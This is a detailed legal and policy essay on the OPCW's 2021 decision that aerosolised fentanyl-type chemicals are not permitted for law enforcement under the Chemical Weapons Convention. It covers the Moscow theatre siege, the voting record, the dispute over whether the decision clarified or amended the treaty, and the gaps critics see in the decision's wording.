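# The OPCW's 2021 decision on CNS-acting chemicals as a model for closing treaty gaps

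## The law-enforcement exemption, the Moscow theatre siege and the 2021 vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. It has 193 States Parties, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements it. The Convention permits some uses of toxic chemicals, including law enforcement. On 1 December 2021 the OPCW's plenary body, the Conference of the States Parties, voted that spraying people with chemicals that act on the central nervous system ("CNS-acting chemicals") does not count as law enforcement. The best known of these chemicals are fentanyl and its relatives, which anaesthetists give to patients one at a time under close watch. In 2002 Russian forces released such chemicals into a Moscow theatre full of hostages, and more than a hundred of the hostages died.

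The Conference adopted an "understanding" of the existing text rather than amending the Convention. This was an interpretive decision, in which a treaty's governing body settles how its members should read a passage they had been reading in different ways. An amendment would have been much harder to pass, since one state's vote against is enough to block it. The episode therefore has obvious appeal as a model for other treaties that have to keep up with technology, because a two-thirds vote at an annual meeting dealt with a gap that the negotiators had left three decades earlier. Ten states voted no, and Russia's ambassador, Shulgin (2021), had already complained that the text circumvented the amendment procedure.

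### What the text left open

The ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) depends on what a chemical is intended for. Under Article II(1)(a), as published by the OPCW, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. It allows a waterworks to keep a drum of chlorine that would be illegal in a shell. It also covers new chemicals before they are added to the Convention's lists, called schedules, which inspectors use to decide what to look at.

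Article II(2) defines toxic chemicals very broadly, as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, permanent harm or "temporary incapacitation". A knockout gas is therefore a toxic chemical even if everyone exposed to it recovers, and its legal status depends on what its owner intends to use it for.

Article II(9) permits the use of toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and military purposes that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare. The last item on its list, II(9)(d), is "Law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Article II(7) defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical that rapidly produces irritation or disabling effects which "disappear within a short time following termination of exposure". Tear gas is the standard example. Article I(5) forbids the use of riot control agents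 as a method of warfare, so police may fire tear gas at a crowd but an army may not fire it at enemy troops.

The word "including" causes the problem because it implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control, and no article specifies which chemicals police may use for those other purposes. The drafters could have limited the exemption to riot control agents, a term they had already defined, but they did not, and they also left "law enforcement" undefined. Richard Guthrie, who reports on OPCW meetings, explained in CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) that this was deliberate, because the negotiators needed some ambiguous terms to reach consensus on the whole text, and "law enforcement" was a key one.

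The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) read the exemption narrowly. In a 2018 statement reproduced in Dando (2020), it said that police use of toxic chemicals as weapons "should be limited to riot control agents only". On the broad reading, police may use stronger chemicals if the type and quantity suit the job. People usually had hijackings or hostage rescues in mind. Michael Crowley, an arms-control researcher writing for the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018), noted that incapacitating weapons are absolutely prohibited in armed conflict and that the disagreement was only about law enforcement.

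The drafters' use of the word "including" is a difficulty for the narrow reading, but under the broad reading it is unclear what would stop a state from developing and stockpiling incapacitating weapons for its army and labelling them police equipment. The second problem looks worse for a disarmament treaty, and it was the one the United States stressed after the vote.

### Moscow, October 2002

The question became a practical one on 23 October 2002, when about 40 armed attackers from Chechnya seized the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow and took about 900 people hostage. *Fentanyl* (May, 2015) puts the number of hostages at 850. The attackers demanded an end to the war in Chechnya, placed explosives around the theatre, and threatened to set them off if the authorities tried to end the siege by force. On 26 October Russian special forces released a chemical aerosol into the building, went in and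 killed the attackers. According to Becky Little on the History Channel's website, officials later discovered that the bombs were dummies, though nobody outside could have known that at the time.

The aerosol reached the hostages as well as the attackers. Counts of the dead range from about 120 to 130. The lowest were made while hostages were still dying in hospital, and those close to 130 usually include the few hostages whom the attackers had shot. The figure of 125, which recurs in the literature on chemical weapons, is for deaths that resulted from the aerosol.

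Russia never named the agent and acknowledged only that it contained compounds related to fentanyl. A British laboratory identified it ten years later. In *Analysis of clothing and urine from Moscow theatre siege casualties*, Riches and colleagues (2012) tested extracts from the clothing of two British survivors and urine from a third. They used liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry, a standard way to separate the compounds in a sample and identify each by mass, and found two anaesthetics, carfentanil and remifentanil. Samples from three survivors are probably enough to establish which drugs were in the air, though they would be very few for most other purposes.

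Riches and colleagues attribute the 125 deaths to a combination of the aerosol and inadequate medical care. The relative importance of these causes matters because a better-prepared police force might use the same chemicals acceptably if poor care caused most of the deaths, but preparation would not help if the aerosol did.

The European Court of Human Rights considered the assault and the rescue separately in *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), a case brought by survivors and relatives of the dead. It found that the decision to storm the theatre and use the gas did not violate the right to life, because the danger to the hostages was real and, in the judges' view, the gas left them a good chance of surviving. It ruled against Russia on the rescue, citing a late start to the evacuation, poor coordination and exchange of information between the services, and too little medical help on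 the spot. It also found the later investigation inadequate. The court was applying the European Convention on Human Rights, so its judgment did not change the meaning of "law enforcement" in the Chemical Weapons Convention. If anything, it gave some support to the broad reading, because an international court had examined the one large-scale use of these chemicals and declined to condemn the choice to use them.

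### From joint papers to a draft decision

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts who advise the Director-General, had been sceptical from the start. In its 2003 report, which Guthrie quotes, the board thought it unlikely that anyone would find a compound of this type with a sufficient margin of safety. By 2008 it was worried that drug research was turning up many new compounds that act selectively on the central nervous system.

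Diplomats were slower, and spent years talking about "incapacitants", a vague word that Australia thought was holding the debate back. In 2014 Australia proposed "CNS-acting chemicals" instead, and in December 2015 it introduced a joint paper on behalf of 22 states. According to the *Statement by the Delegation of Australia* (2015), the states asked only that the OPCW start discussing these chemicals and that governments able to do so make their own positions known.

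The OPCW's *Aerosolisation of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals for Law Enforcement Purposes* (2016), which 36 states signed, gives the fullest version of the sponsors' case. It uses a Swiss line to distinguish riot control agents, which "make you run away from the scene", from CNS-acting chemicals, which make you fall down. The distinction matters because people who run from tear gas end their own exposure, while those who collapse keep breathing the chemical and their dose keeps rising. How much harm the dose does depends on a person's age, weight, health and other medicines, and a commander outside the building cannot adjust for any of this. The sponsors reissued the paper with more signatories each time, with 39 in the OPCW's March 2017 version and more than 40 in the OPCW's November 2018 version.

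In April 2018, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board reported that nobody had discovered or developed a chemical that incapacitates people almost at once, for some hours, with no risk to their health (*Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology*, 2018). According to the report, fentanyl and similar drugs are safe enough under controlled medical conditions, but as an aerosol they "can have a very low safety margin" because the aerosol spreads unevenly, people respond differently, and the user needs it to work fast. These problems compound one another, so a dose that incapacitates the most resistant gunman before he can react is likely to be too much for someone else in the room. The Board also rejected the term "non-lethal" for such chemicals because toxicity always depends on dose.

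The experts were just as firm that CNS-acting chemicals do not meet the definition of riot control agents in Article II(7). Riot control agents act mainly on sensory nerves in the eyes, nose, airways and skin, whereas CNS-acting chemicals impair thinking and movement and eventually cause unconsciousness. The Board had earlier reviewed 59 candidate chemicals and accepted 17 as riot control agents. The experts declined to go further, writing that the technical discussion was "exhausted" and the issue was "now in the policy domain".

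Showing that fentanyl is not a riot control agent does not put it outside the law-enforcement exemption, because the exemption is not confined to riot control agents. The sponsors therefore relied on the general purpose criterion. They reasoned that if nobody can control the dose of an aerosolised CNS-acting chemical, its use cannot be consistent with a law-enforcement purpose. McKendry (2019), Australia's deputy representative, made roughly this argument to the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-member steering body, when it received the first draft decision in October 2019.

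Switzerland introduced that draft for 23 states. Its ambassador, Walker-Nederkoorn (2019), told the Council that the draft would create no new legal obligations and would leave legitimate medical uses alone. McKendry added that the sponsors were not trying to amend the Convention, define law enforcement for anyone, or restrict tear gas. These reassurances also established the legal theory behind the whole effort, which was that the Convention did not need amending because the text created no new obligations.

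The sponsors had hoped to finish in 2020, but the draft went through at least six revisions. During the revisions, China, Iran and Syria submitted a paper on the draft's "technical ambiguity and legal uncertainty", Russia submitted a set of questions and answers, and the United States replied with a working paper. In November 2020, 29 states declared in the OPCW's *Joint Statement* (2020) that after more than a decade of outreach it was time to act.

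On 11 March 2021, Russia moved to postpone the matter to the Council's next session and lost, 5 to 27, with nine abstentions. The Council then adopted the recommendation by 28 votes to 3 (China, Iran and Russia), with ten abstentions, as the OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Sixth Session of the Executive Council* (2021) records. Decisions on matters of substance need two thirds of all Council members, present or not, which is 28 of 41, so the recommendation passed with no vote to spare. The 27 states that had voted against postponement all voted for the recommendation, and the twenty-eighth vote came from Senegal, which had abstained on Russia's motion. The Philippines, a co-sponsor of the draft, abstained.

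### The five paragraphs

The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) has only five operative paragraphs, after a preamble that reviews the definitions in Article II and the Board's findings. In the first and most important of these paragraphs, the Conference declares that releasing these chemicals as an aerosol "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes", so the law-enforcement exemption does not cover it. Under Article II(1)(a), a fentanyl spray meant for police use is therefore a chemical weapon, because it is a toxic chemical with no permitted purpose, and Article I bars a state from developing or stockpiling it as well as from using it.

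Paragraph 2 says the decision does not affect the use of these chemicals for other permitted purposes, so anaesthetists and drug companies can continue to use them. Paragraph 1 covers only "aerosolised" use. Quinn (2022) reported in *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* that the ICRC welcomed the decision but wanted it to cover other means of delivery too.

In paragraph 3 the Conference ties its understanding to "the current state of scientific and technological progress" and asks the Director-General to have the Scientific Advisory Board keep the subject under review. The Board is to report at least at every Review Conference, a special session normally held every five years. The sponsors based their argument on empirical claims about doses and safety margins, so it makes sense to keep checking those claims. If a state one day claims to have a safe agent, paragraph 3 is also an obvious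 place for it to start challenging the understanding.

By the same reasoning, paragraph 4 treats any munition or device built specifically to kill or injure people with an aerosolised CNS-acting chemical as a chemical weapon, and Article I would prohibit its use. This paragraph therefore matters most for the worry about disguised military programmes. Quinn quotes the US State Department as saying that countries can no longer pursue an offensive capability "under the guise of doing so for law enforcement". Paragraph 5 takes note of a report by the Director-General on the cost and administrative implications.

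### The vote in the Conference

Under Article VIII, paragraph 18, of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference should decide matters of substance by consensus as far as possible. If members cannot reach consensus when an issue comes up, the chair must defer the vote for 24 hours and try to bring them to agreement during that time. If that fails, two thirds of the members "present and voting" can carry the decision. In practice, a member asks for a roll call, the chair consults delegations individually, and after the delay each delegation in turn answers yes, no or abstention (Quinn, 2021, *OPCW: 26th Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

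The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records 85 votes in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions. Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, China, Iran, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe voted against. Syria had joined China, Iran and Russia in a statement before the vote but could not vote itself. The Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* reports that the Conference had suspended Syria's voting rights that April over its use of chemical weapons. Armenia spoke for the Collective Security Treaty Organization, Russia's military alliance, but then abstained, as did Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Of Russia's five allies in the organization, only Belarus and Tajikistan voted with it.

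Under the Conference's rule, abstentions do not count as votes, so the sponsors needed 64 of the 95 votes cast. They won 85, or 89%, but those 85 states made up only 44% of the 193 parties. Another 65 parties do not appear in the tally, including 41 that did not attend the session. Had the Conference used the Council's stricter rule, which requires two thirds of the whole membership, the sponsors would have needed 129 votes and fallen 44 short.

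Despite the 89% majority, if all 33 abstainers had voted no, the count would have been 85 to 43 and the decision would have failed by a single vote. The abstainers included India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Quinn notes that several states abstained in the session's roll-call votes because they wanted the Conference to act only by consensus, so an abstention did not necessarily mean support for knockout gas. Pakistan's ambassador warned that without consensus the OPCW would get nothing except "politicization and hollow grandstanding".

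## Whether the decision clarified the Convention or amended it

Neither side in the 2021 vote disputed that changing Article II of the Convention requires an amendment, but they disagreed about whether the decision changed it. The sponsors held that a fentanyl aerosol had always been illegal as a police weapon, and that the Conference was recording this. Russia, China, Iran and Syria held that no such rule existed and that a majority was creating one without their consent.

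### The sponsors' argument

The case that Australia, Switzerland, the United States and their co-sponsors made is short enough to set out as premises:

1. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.
2. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but CNS-acting chemicals released as an aerosol have too low a safety margin to fit it.
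3. The ban on chemical weapons therefore covered them already.

The opening premise is close to the wording of Article II(1)(a), so the argument depends mainly on the claim about safety. Walker-Nederkoorn (2021), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn*, told the Conference that the draft "reaffirms" how the Convention applies. In the joint statement of November 2020, which the OPCW published, 29 states called it "neither a new agreement nor an amendment" and said talk of a new ban was misplaced. South Korea's delegate, whom Quinn quotes, told the Conference that the decision "does not create any obligations for States Parties". Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with a text under which a canister in a police store counts as a chemical weapon. The delegate presumably meant that the obligation comes from the 1993 treaty.

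This theory is awkward for Moscow because, if the ban already applied in 2021, it is hard to see why it did not apply in October 2002, when fentanyl was no safer. The 29 states avoided this question by declaring that they did not aim "to reconsider past activities".

The sponsors also avoided the older dispute over whether police may use anything stronger than riot control agents. On the narrow reading, police may not, and fentanyl's safety margin is irrelevant. The sponsors argued from safety instead, so a state could vote yes whichever reading it held, and the decision left the dispute unsettled. But the sponsors' conclusion holds only as long as the facts about safety do, whereas the narrow reading would still apply if chemists developed a safer chemical.

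### What the objectors attacked

China, Iran, Russia and Syria set out the opponents' case in their *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations*, which Iran's delegation read out. They pointed out that Article II expressly permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and concluded that states may "choose their own method" as long as they respect the general purpose criterion. The sponsors accept that the exemption exists but rely on the condition attached to it, so the disagreement is over who decides whether a chemical meets that condition. Russia's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) calls the choice of means "a sovereign and strictly internal affair of each State". That cannot be right as it stands, because the same condition governs every other permitted purpose and would restrain nobody if each state had the last word on its own chemicals.

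The claim about safety is more vulnerable. Iran (2021) told the Executive Council that the draft rested on a "false assumption" that all CNS-acting chemicals have a low safety margin as aerosols. It conceded that fentanyls might, but offered the benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives that includes Valium, as a counterexample. It argued that one of them, flunitrazepam, is less toxic than CS, the common tear gas. Russia had already complained in *On an Understanding Regarding the Aerosolized Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2020) that nobody had specified what safety margin would be enough.

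These points are fair, because the Scientific Advisory Board wrote only that such chemicals "can have" a very low safety margin, and the decision covers the whole class without setting a threshold. The best reply is that the Board also knew of no safe knockout chemical of any family. Low toxicity alone is not enough either, since a sedative gentle enough to be safe may act too slowly to stop a gunman. Still, the sponsors judged from the science that the margin was too low for law enforcement, and a state could accept all the measurements and judge differently.

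Russia and Iran also complained that the draft defined none of its key terms. Russia argued that "CNS-acting" does not identify a distinct group of chemicals, because any chemical that irritates the senses involves the central nervous system through the nerves. It also argued that "aerosolised" might cover tear gas, which police also release as an aerosol. The Board's distinction between chemicals that act mainly on sensory nerves and those that act mainly on the brain answers most of this. Fentanyl would still belong to the category even if its boundary were unclear, and the Convention has been in force since 1997 without a definition of "law enforcement".

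Russia was correct that the Scientific Advisory Board never recommended a ban. But the sponsors needed only a finding of fact from the Board, which they had. Governments were responsible for deciding whether to act on that finding, as the Board had said.

The remaining objection is that the decision creates new obligations, contrary to the sponsors' conclusion. Russia argued that governments would have to rewrite the rules on what equipment their police may use. Some might, but if the treaty, correctly read, requires the change, their old rules already failed to comply with it. The objection therefore holds only if Russia's reading of Article II was right. The sponsors' phrase "no new obligations" is likewise true only if their own reading was right.

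Russia's question-and-answer paper seems inconsistent on whether the draft decision clarified the Convention or went beyond it. In the answer to its seventh question, Russia accused Western countries of developing "non-lethal weapons" from incapacitating chemicals for police use. It argued that this contradicts the Convention because, under Article II(2), such chemicals are toxic chemicals "falling under the definition of chemical weapons". It then called the sponsors' draft, which it said lacked a list, the "first correct interpretation" of these chemicals, and praised Germany and Switzerland for limiting their police to riot control agents. Elsewhere in the paper, Russia argued that the draft goes beyond the Convention and that states fighting terrorists have no alternative to a chemical that people inhale.

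Russia may have been applying only half of the definition, under which a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, but this does little to explain its inconsistency. The American researchers whose work Russia complained about said it was for law enforcement. If the law enforcement exemption did not cover American calmatives, it did not cover a Russian aerosol either. The inconsistency weakens the claim that the sponsors invented their reading, though it does not prove them right, since a state can argue badly for a sound position.

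### Three ways to change the rules

Russia preferred an amendment under Article XV(1) to (3). Any party may propose one, and if a third of the parties support considering it further, the Director-General convenes an Amendment Conference. The conference adopts the amendment if a majority of all parties vote for it and none vote against it. The amendment takes effect for all parties once every state that voted for it has ratified it.

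Shulgin (2021), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, described this as a requirement of "full consensus", which slightly overstates it, since states can abstain or be absent without blocking an amendment. The 2021 text would still have failed both requirements, because ten states voted against it and its 85 supporters were 12 short of the 97 needed for a majority of the 193 states parties. Russia was in effect proposing a procedure that would have let it veto the text.

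Article XV(4) and (5) of the Convention set out a simplified procedure for administrative or technical changes to its annexes and for all changes to the Annex on Chemicals, which contains the schedules. If the Executive Council recommends a change and no state objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a state objects, the Conference decides by its ordinary rule, so two thirds of those voting can override the objection. An approved change binds all parties without ratification, normally 180 days after the Director-General notifies them.

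In November 2019 the Conference used this procedure to add the novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list, after the 2018 attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. It adopted two proposals by consensus, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia, and the changes took effect in June 2020. In March 2020 Russia praised the outcome as proof that the OPCW could deal with new weapons.

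The sponsors could have proposed adding fentanyls to Schedule 1. States may use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, so listing fentanyls would have ruled out police use. It would also have put one of the world's most common anaesthetics under controls meant for nerve agents, and chemists could have evaded the list by making a new variant.

The sponsors instead used Article VIII(19), which allows the Conference to "take decisions on any questions, matters or issues related to this Convention". This is the easiest route because it requires no Amendment Conference or ratification, and its wording is broad enough to cover a decision on what "law enforcement" means. The article does not specify how such a decision affects a state that votes against it. The annex procedure helps the objectors because it shows that the drafters knew how to let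 a majority bind a minority, but chose a different rule for the articles.

### Whether a majority can fix the meaning

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general law on how states make and interpret treaties. Its Article 31(3)(a) requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account "any subsequent agreement between the parties regarding the interpretation of the treaty". Such an agreement can support an interpretation that goes some way beyond the ordinary meaning of the words, but the phrase "between the parties" poses a difficulty for the decision's sponsors.

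The International Law Commission (2018), the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, concluded that a decision by a conference of states parties counts as a subsequent agreement only so far as it expresses "agreement in substance between the parties", whatever the voting procedure (Conclusion 11). Even consensus is not always enough, because states sometimes let a text pass while rejecting its content. Conflicting positions on a treaty's meaning rule out an agreement (Conclusion 10).

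Strictly speaking, Conclusion 11 does not cover the OPCW. The Commission's commentary names the OPCW as an example of an organisation whose members meet as one of its organs, and deals with such bodies under Conclusion 12. A subsequent agreement under Conclusion 12 also requires the agreement of all the parties, so the difference is limited. But Conclusion 12 adds that an organisation's own practice in applying its founding treaty "may contribute" to interpretation, and it does not mention unanimity. This gives the sponsors' reading some support but does not make it binding.

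The nearest judicial precedent is *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), in which the International Court of Justice rejected an argument by Australia, a leading sponsor of the OPCW decision. The whaling convention expressly permits killing whales for scientific research, but Australia argued that Japan could do so only where non-lethal methods were inadequate. It relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission. The judges held that resolutions adopted "without the support of all States parties", and in particular without Japan's, could not be a subsequent agreement, and that those adopted by consensus did not go as far as Australia claimed.

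The result looks much the same for Russia as for Japan. The sponsors can reply that the whaling resolutions were recommendations, whereas the OPCW's Conference has an express power to take decisions. They can also point out that the judges gave the resolutions some weight, holding that Japan had a duty to cooperate with the whaling commission and so should give "due regard" to its recommendations. *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood* went further and treated the resolutions of a body in which all members sit as part of the parties' subsequent practice, which can help in interpreting a treaty.

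The sponsors could argue that ten votes against the decision are too few to matter, but nobody can infer consent from states that voted no and called the decision void. The International Law Commission does cite a case in which the European Court of Human Rights found "practically universal agreement" despite two possible exceptions. The Commission also accepts that silence can sometimes amount to consent, so some of the 98 parties that neither supported nor opposed the decision might count as having accepted it. However, courts do not infer consent easily.

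The majority did not bind Russia, China or Iran to its reading of "law enforcement", but that does not mean it amended the Convention. In its commentary, the Commission warns against presuming that states meant to modify a treaty when they may only have meant to interpret it. A decision that falls short of a subsequent agreement can still serve as a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention. Interpreters may use such means to settle a phrase that is still ambiguous after they have read it in context, and "law enforcement" is a good candidate because the negotiators deliberately left it ambiguous. The decision probably has a stronger effect on the states that voted for it, because good faith would make it hard for them to adopt the opposite reading later.

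The parties could also come to agree. In the Commission's view, agreement is absent only "for as long as" their positions conflict. Syria has changed governments since it joined the other three objectors, and Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026) that the Council had backed Qatar's proposal to restore those rights. That does not commit Syria to the sponsors' reading, and even if Syria accepted it, the objections of Russia, China and Iran would remain.

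### The 2018 precedent and the quarrel over consensus

The objectors had lost a similar argument in June 2018, when a special session of the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, its permanent staff, identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia protested that only an amendment could give the organisation this task. Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, agreed that the Conference had exceeded its powers. He relied on a 1996 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice held that following the voting rules does not give a body legal powers it lacks.

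That principle applies equally to the 2021 decision, so 85 votes alone do not settle the matter. The rest of his argument fits the decision poorly. He objected mainly that the Conference had assigned its staff a job that the Convention does not give them and had intruded on the UN Security Council's role. The 2021 decision gives the staff no powers of investigation, and it concerns the meaning of the Convention's own definitions, which is much closer to the Conference's ordinary business.

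The two decisions also rely on different people to carry them out. The Secretariat set up its investigation team with money from the OPCW's budget, and the team could work whether or not Russia thought it lawful. Quinn recounts that Russia was still trying at the 2021 session to get paragraphs about the team removed from the annual report. The understanding on CNS-acting chemicals has no such team or budget, and it works only if police forces and defence ministries follow it, including those of the states that reject it.

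Both disputes stem from a disagreement about whether states can settle the matter by vote. Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, claimed after the 2021 vote that the OPCW can take decisions "solely on a consensus basis", according to the Russian state news agency TASS. That is wrong, since Article VIII(18) provides for a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. Russia had made a better argument in its question-and-answer paper, where it accepted that states can reach an "understanding" of a treaty but insisted that all of them must share it. This is close to the International Law Commission's view of a subsequent agreement. France voted yes but hinted at the same worry in its *Statement by the Delegation of the French Republic to the OPCW* (2021), which asked for further talks that might bring delegations "closer to a convergence of views".

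Relations have not improved since. The Conference ended its November 2024 session without considering or adopting a report of its proceedings, according to the OPCW's *Chairperson's Report of the Proceedings of the Twenty-Ninth Session of the Conference* (2024). A year later, China complained in *Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025) that states "increasingly default to decision-making by voting" and warned that the Convention "must not be misinterpreted". It repeated the complaint in its *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation During the General Debate* (2025), adding that states should avoid forcing votes. China has an obvious interest in requiring consensus, which would give it a veto. But every contested vote also makes it harder to claim that the parties share an understanding, which the 2021 decision needs if it is to bind everyone.

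The International Court of Justice could settle part of this. Under Article XIV(5), the Conference or the Executive Council may ask it for an advisory opinion on a legal question within the OPCW's work, if the UN General Assembly authorises the request. The opinion would not bind Russia, but it could address whether Article VIII(19) lets the Conference interpret the Convention by majority, and what such an interpretation means for states that voted against it. The judges could not establish whether a safe knockout gas exists, though they could take the Scientific Advisory Board's findings as evidence.

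Neither side has much reason to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The objectors would struggle to win the two-thirds majority a request needs. The sponsors might win it, but they would be risking a decision they already have. That risk is smaller than it looks, because the judges could find that the Conference had no power to bind the minority and still conclude that Article II never allowed police to spray fentanyl. Russia would then be bound by the treaty it ratified, regardless of the vote.

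## What the decision covers and what has followed from it

The effect of the 2021 decision depends on some narrow wording, even for states that accept it. Crowley and Dando (2024), two researchers at the University of Bradford, told the Conference in *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons* that the decision was a "significant advance" but left too much out. They agree with the sponsors that it clarified an existing ban.

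### Where the wording stops

The decision neither defines "CNS-acting chemicals" nor lists any. This omission hardly matters for fentanyl, but it matters for drugs that paralyse. Crowley and Dando count paralysis among the effects of these weapons. Some drugs cause it by acting on the brain and spinal cord, while others, such as botulinum toxin, block the nerve endings in the muscles. A police force that bought a drug of the second kind could argue that the decision did not cover that drug.

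Crowley and Dando want the OPCW to draw up an indicative list of the chemicals and chemical families that the decision covers. Jonathan Forman, a former secretary to the Scientific Advisory Board, gave the Board a talk on the problems with lists in June 2022. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Fifth Session* (2022), no list can include every chemical that someone might use as a weapon. An indicative list would not be meant to be complete, and it would give police lawyers and customs officers some names to check.

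Even a clear definition would leave out chemicals that act on other parts of the body. The usual concern is bioregulators, the natural chemicals that control vital functions. The decision would not cover one that could make a roomful of people faint by sharply lowering their blood pressure rather than by acting directly on the brain.

The limit to aerosols is harder to defend. An aerosol is a cloud of fine droplets or particles, whereas a gas or vapour consists of separate molecules mixed with the air. Fentanyl is a solid, so anyone who wants a crowd to inhale it has to turn it into an aerosol. Sevoflurane, a common anaesthetic, is a liquid that patients inhale as a vapour. Police who pumped it into a theatre would have as little control over each hostage's dose as the Russian forces did in 2002. According to Crowley and Dando, the Scientific Advisory Board noted in 2023 that the decision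 leaves out gases.

They also point out that the decision does not cover dart guns or frangible projectiles, which break up on impact. This omission makes more sense, because a dart delivers a measured dose to one person, so much of the sponsors' argument about uncontrollable doses does not apply. The dose could still be wrong for that person, and a dart gun can hardly subdue forty gunmen at once. But a state that wanted to ban drugged darts would need a different argument from the one the sponsors used to win the vote.

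General-purpose equipment may fall outside the decision, which treats devices as chemical weapons only if someone "specifically designed" them to harm people with these chemicals. That test comes from Article II of the Convention, and Crowley and Dando worry that air blowers and ordinary sprayers would not meet it. The U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022) describes a real example, the "Fog Maker System" made by the Shahid Meisami Group, an Iranian defence organisation. The machine quickly produces large volumes of smoke or fog, and the department notes that it could also spread debilitating chemicals over a wide area. If its owner filled it with fentanyl for use on a crowd, the fentanyl would be a chemical weapon whatever the machine was built for, but an inspector who found the machine empty would have much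 less evidence of a violation.

None of these omissions amounts to permission, because the general purpose criterion still applies to every toxic chemical, whatever the means of delivery. The sponsors' reasoning about safety also extends easily to vapours. But a state that wanted such a weapon could argue that the Conference had considered the matter and chosen to rule out only aerosols of one class of chemical. Crowley and Dando therefore want further guidance ruling out police weapons that use toxic chemicals to act on the central nervous system or other core body functions, by any means of delivery. If that guidance covered tear gas, it would conflict with the Convention's express permission for riot control, so it would need an exception.

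Finally, they complain that the OPCW has no dedicated process for implementing the decision. The Convention requires states to declare the name and structure of each riot control agent they hold and to update the declaration within 30 days of any change. States should now have to declare any police stock of fentanyl aerosol too, as a chemical weapon that they must destroy. But the Conference set no deadline for states to check their stores and did not ask them to confirm that they had no such stocks.

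The sponsors probably kept the text narrow to win votes. This is an inference, though they did say openly that they wanted to leave medical uses and tear gas alone. The Scientific Advisory Board's safety findings also concerned aerosols, so a wider text would have gone beyond the evidence the sponsors relied on. They had no votes to spare in the Executive Council, and a clause on darts might have lost them a supporter.

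### What has changed for the states that accept it

For the decision's supporters, its main effect is to limit the excuses a government can offer. Before 2021, a state caught with a fentanyl spray could say that it was for the police and that the treaty didn't clearly settle whether such use was allowed. A state that voted for the decision can no longer say this without contradicting itself, and supporters have an agreed answer to any other state that does. The State Department wrote that the United States led the effort partly because of concerns about Iranian and Russian work on these chemicals for offensive purposes.

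OPCW officials also treat the decision as valid, despite the objectors' claim that it has no legal effect. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, drew the Scientific Advisory Board's attention to it in June 2022 and asked for updated advice. He cited it again in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023) as the source of the Board's duty to keep these chemicals under review.

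Three years after the vote, Crowley and Dando were still urging every party to bring its policies into line with the decision, end research on these weapons and destroy any stocks. They did not name a state that had changed a law, declared a stock or closed a programme in response. This evidence does not show that the decision has changed any state's conduct.

That does not prove there was none. Some states, such as Germany and Switzerland, already limited their police to riot control agents and had nothing to change. A government that did hold such a weapon would have had a reason to get rid of it quietly. The sponsors held that the ban had always applied, so a state that declared a stock in 2022 would have been admitting to years of illegal possession.

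The Fifth Review Conference, held in The Hague from 15 to 19 May 2023, was the natural occasion to fill in the details, but it failed to agree on a substantive final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus*, Russia and Syria blocked the draft because they objected to any mention of Syria's use of chemical weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes states repeating positions on Syria that had already led to votes in the OPCW's governing bodies. The conference instead adopted a report stating that it could not reach consensus, according to Richard Guthrie's *The closing of the Fifth Review Conference and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2023).

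The dispute over CNS-acting chemicals did not cause the failure to agree on a final document, but states lost a chance to use that document to request a definition, a list or a deadline. They can still adopt any of these at an ordinary annual session, though they would probably have to hold another vote.

### The states that rejected it

Russia has given no sign of accepting the decision. In *Statement by the Head of the Russian Delegation*, Lysogorskiy (2023) told the Review Conference that Russia could not accept steps to "unilaterally change the scope" of the Convention, and insisted that any fundamental amendment needed the support of every party. His main target was the OPCW team that assigns blame for attacks in Syria, and he did not name the 2021 decision, but Russia had used the same argument against that decision. China's complaints in 2025 about voting and misinterpretation suggest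 that it has not accepted the decision either.

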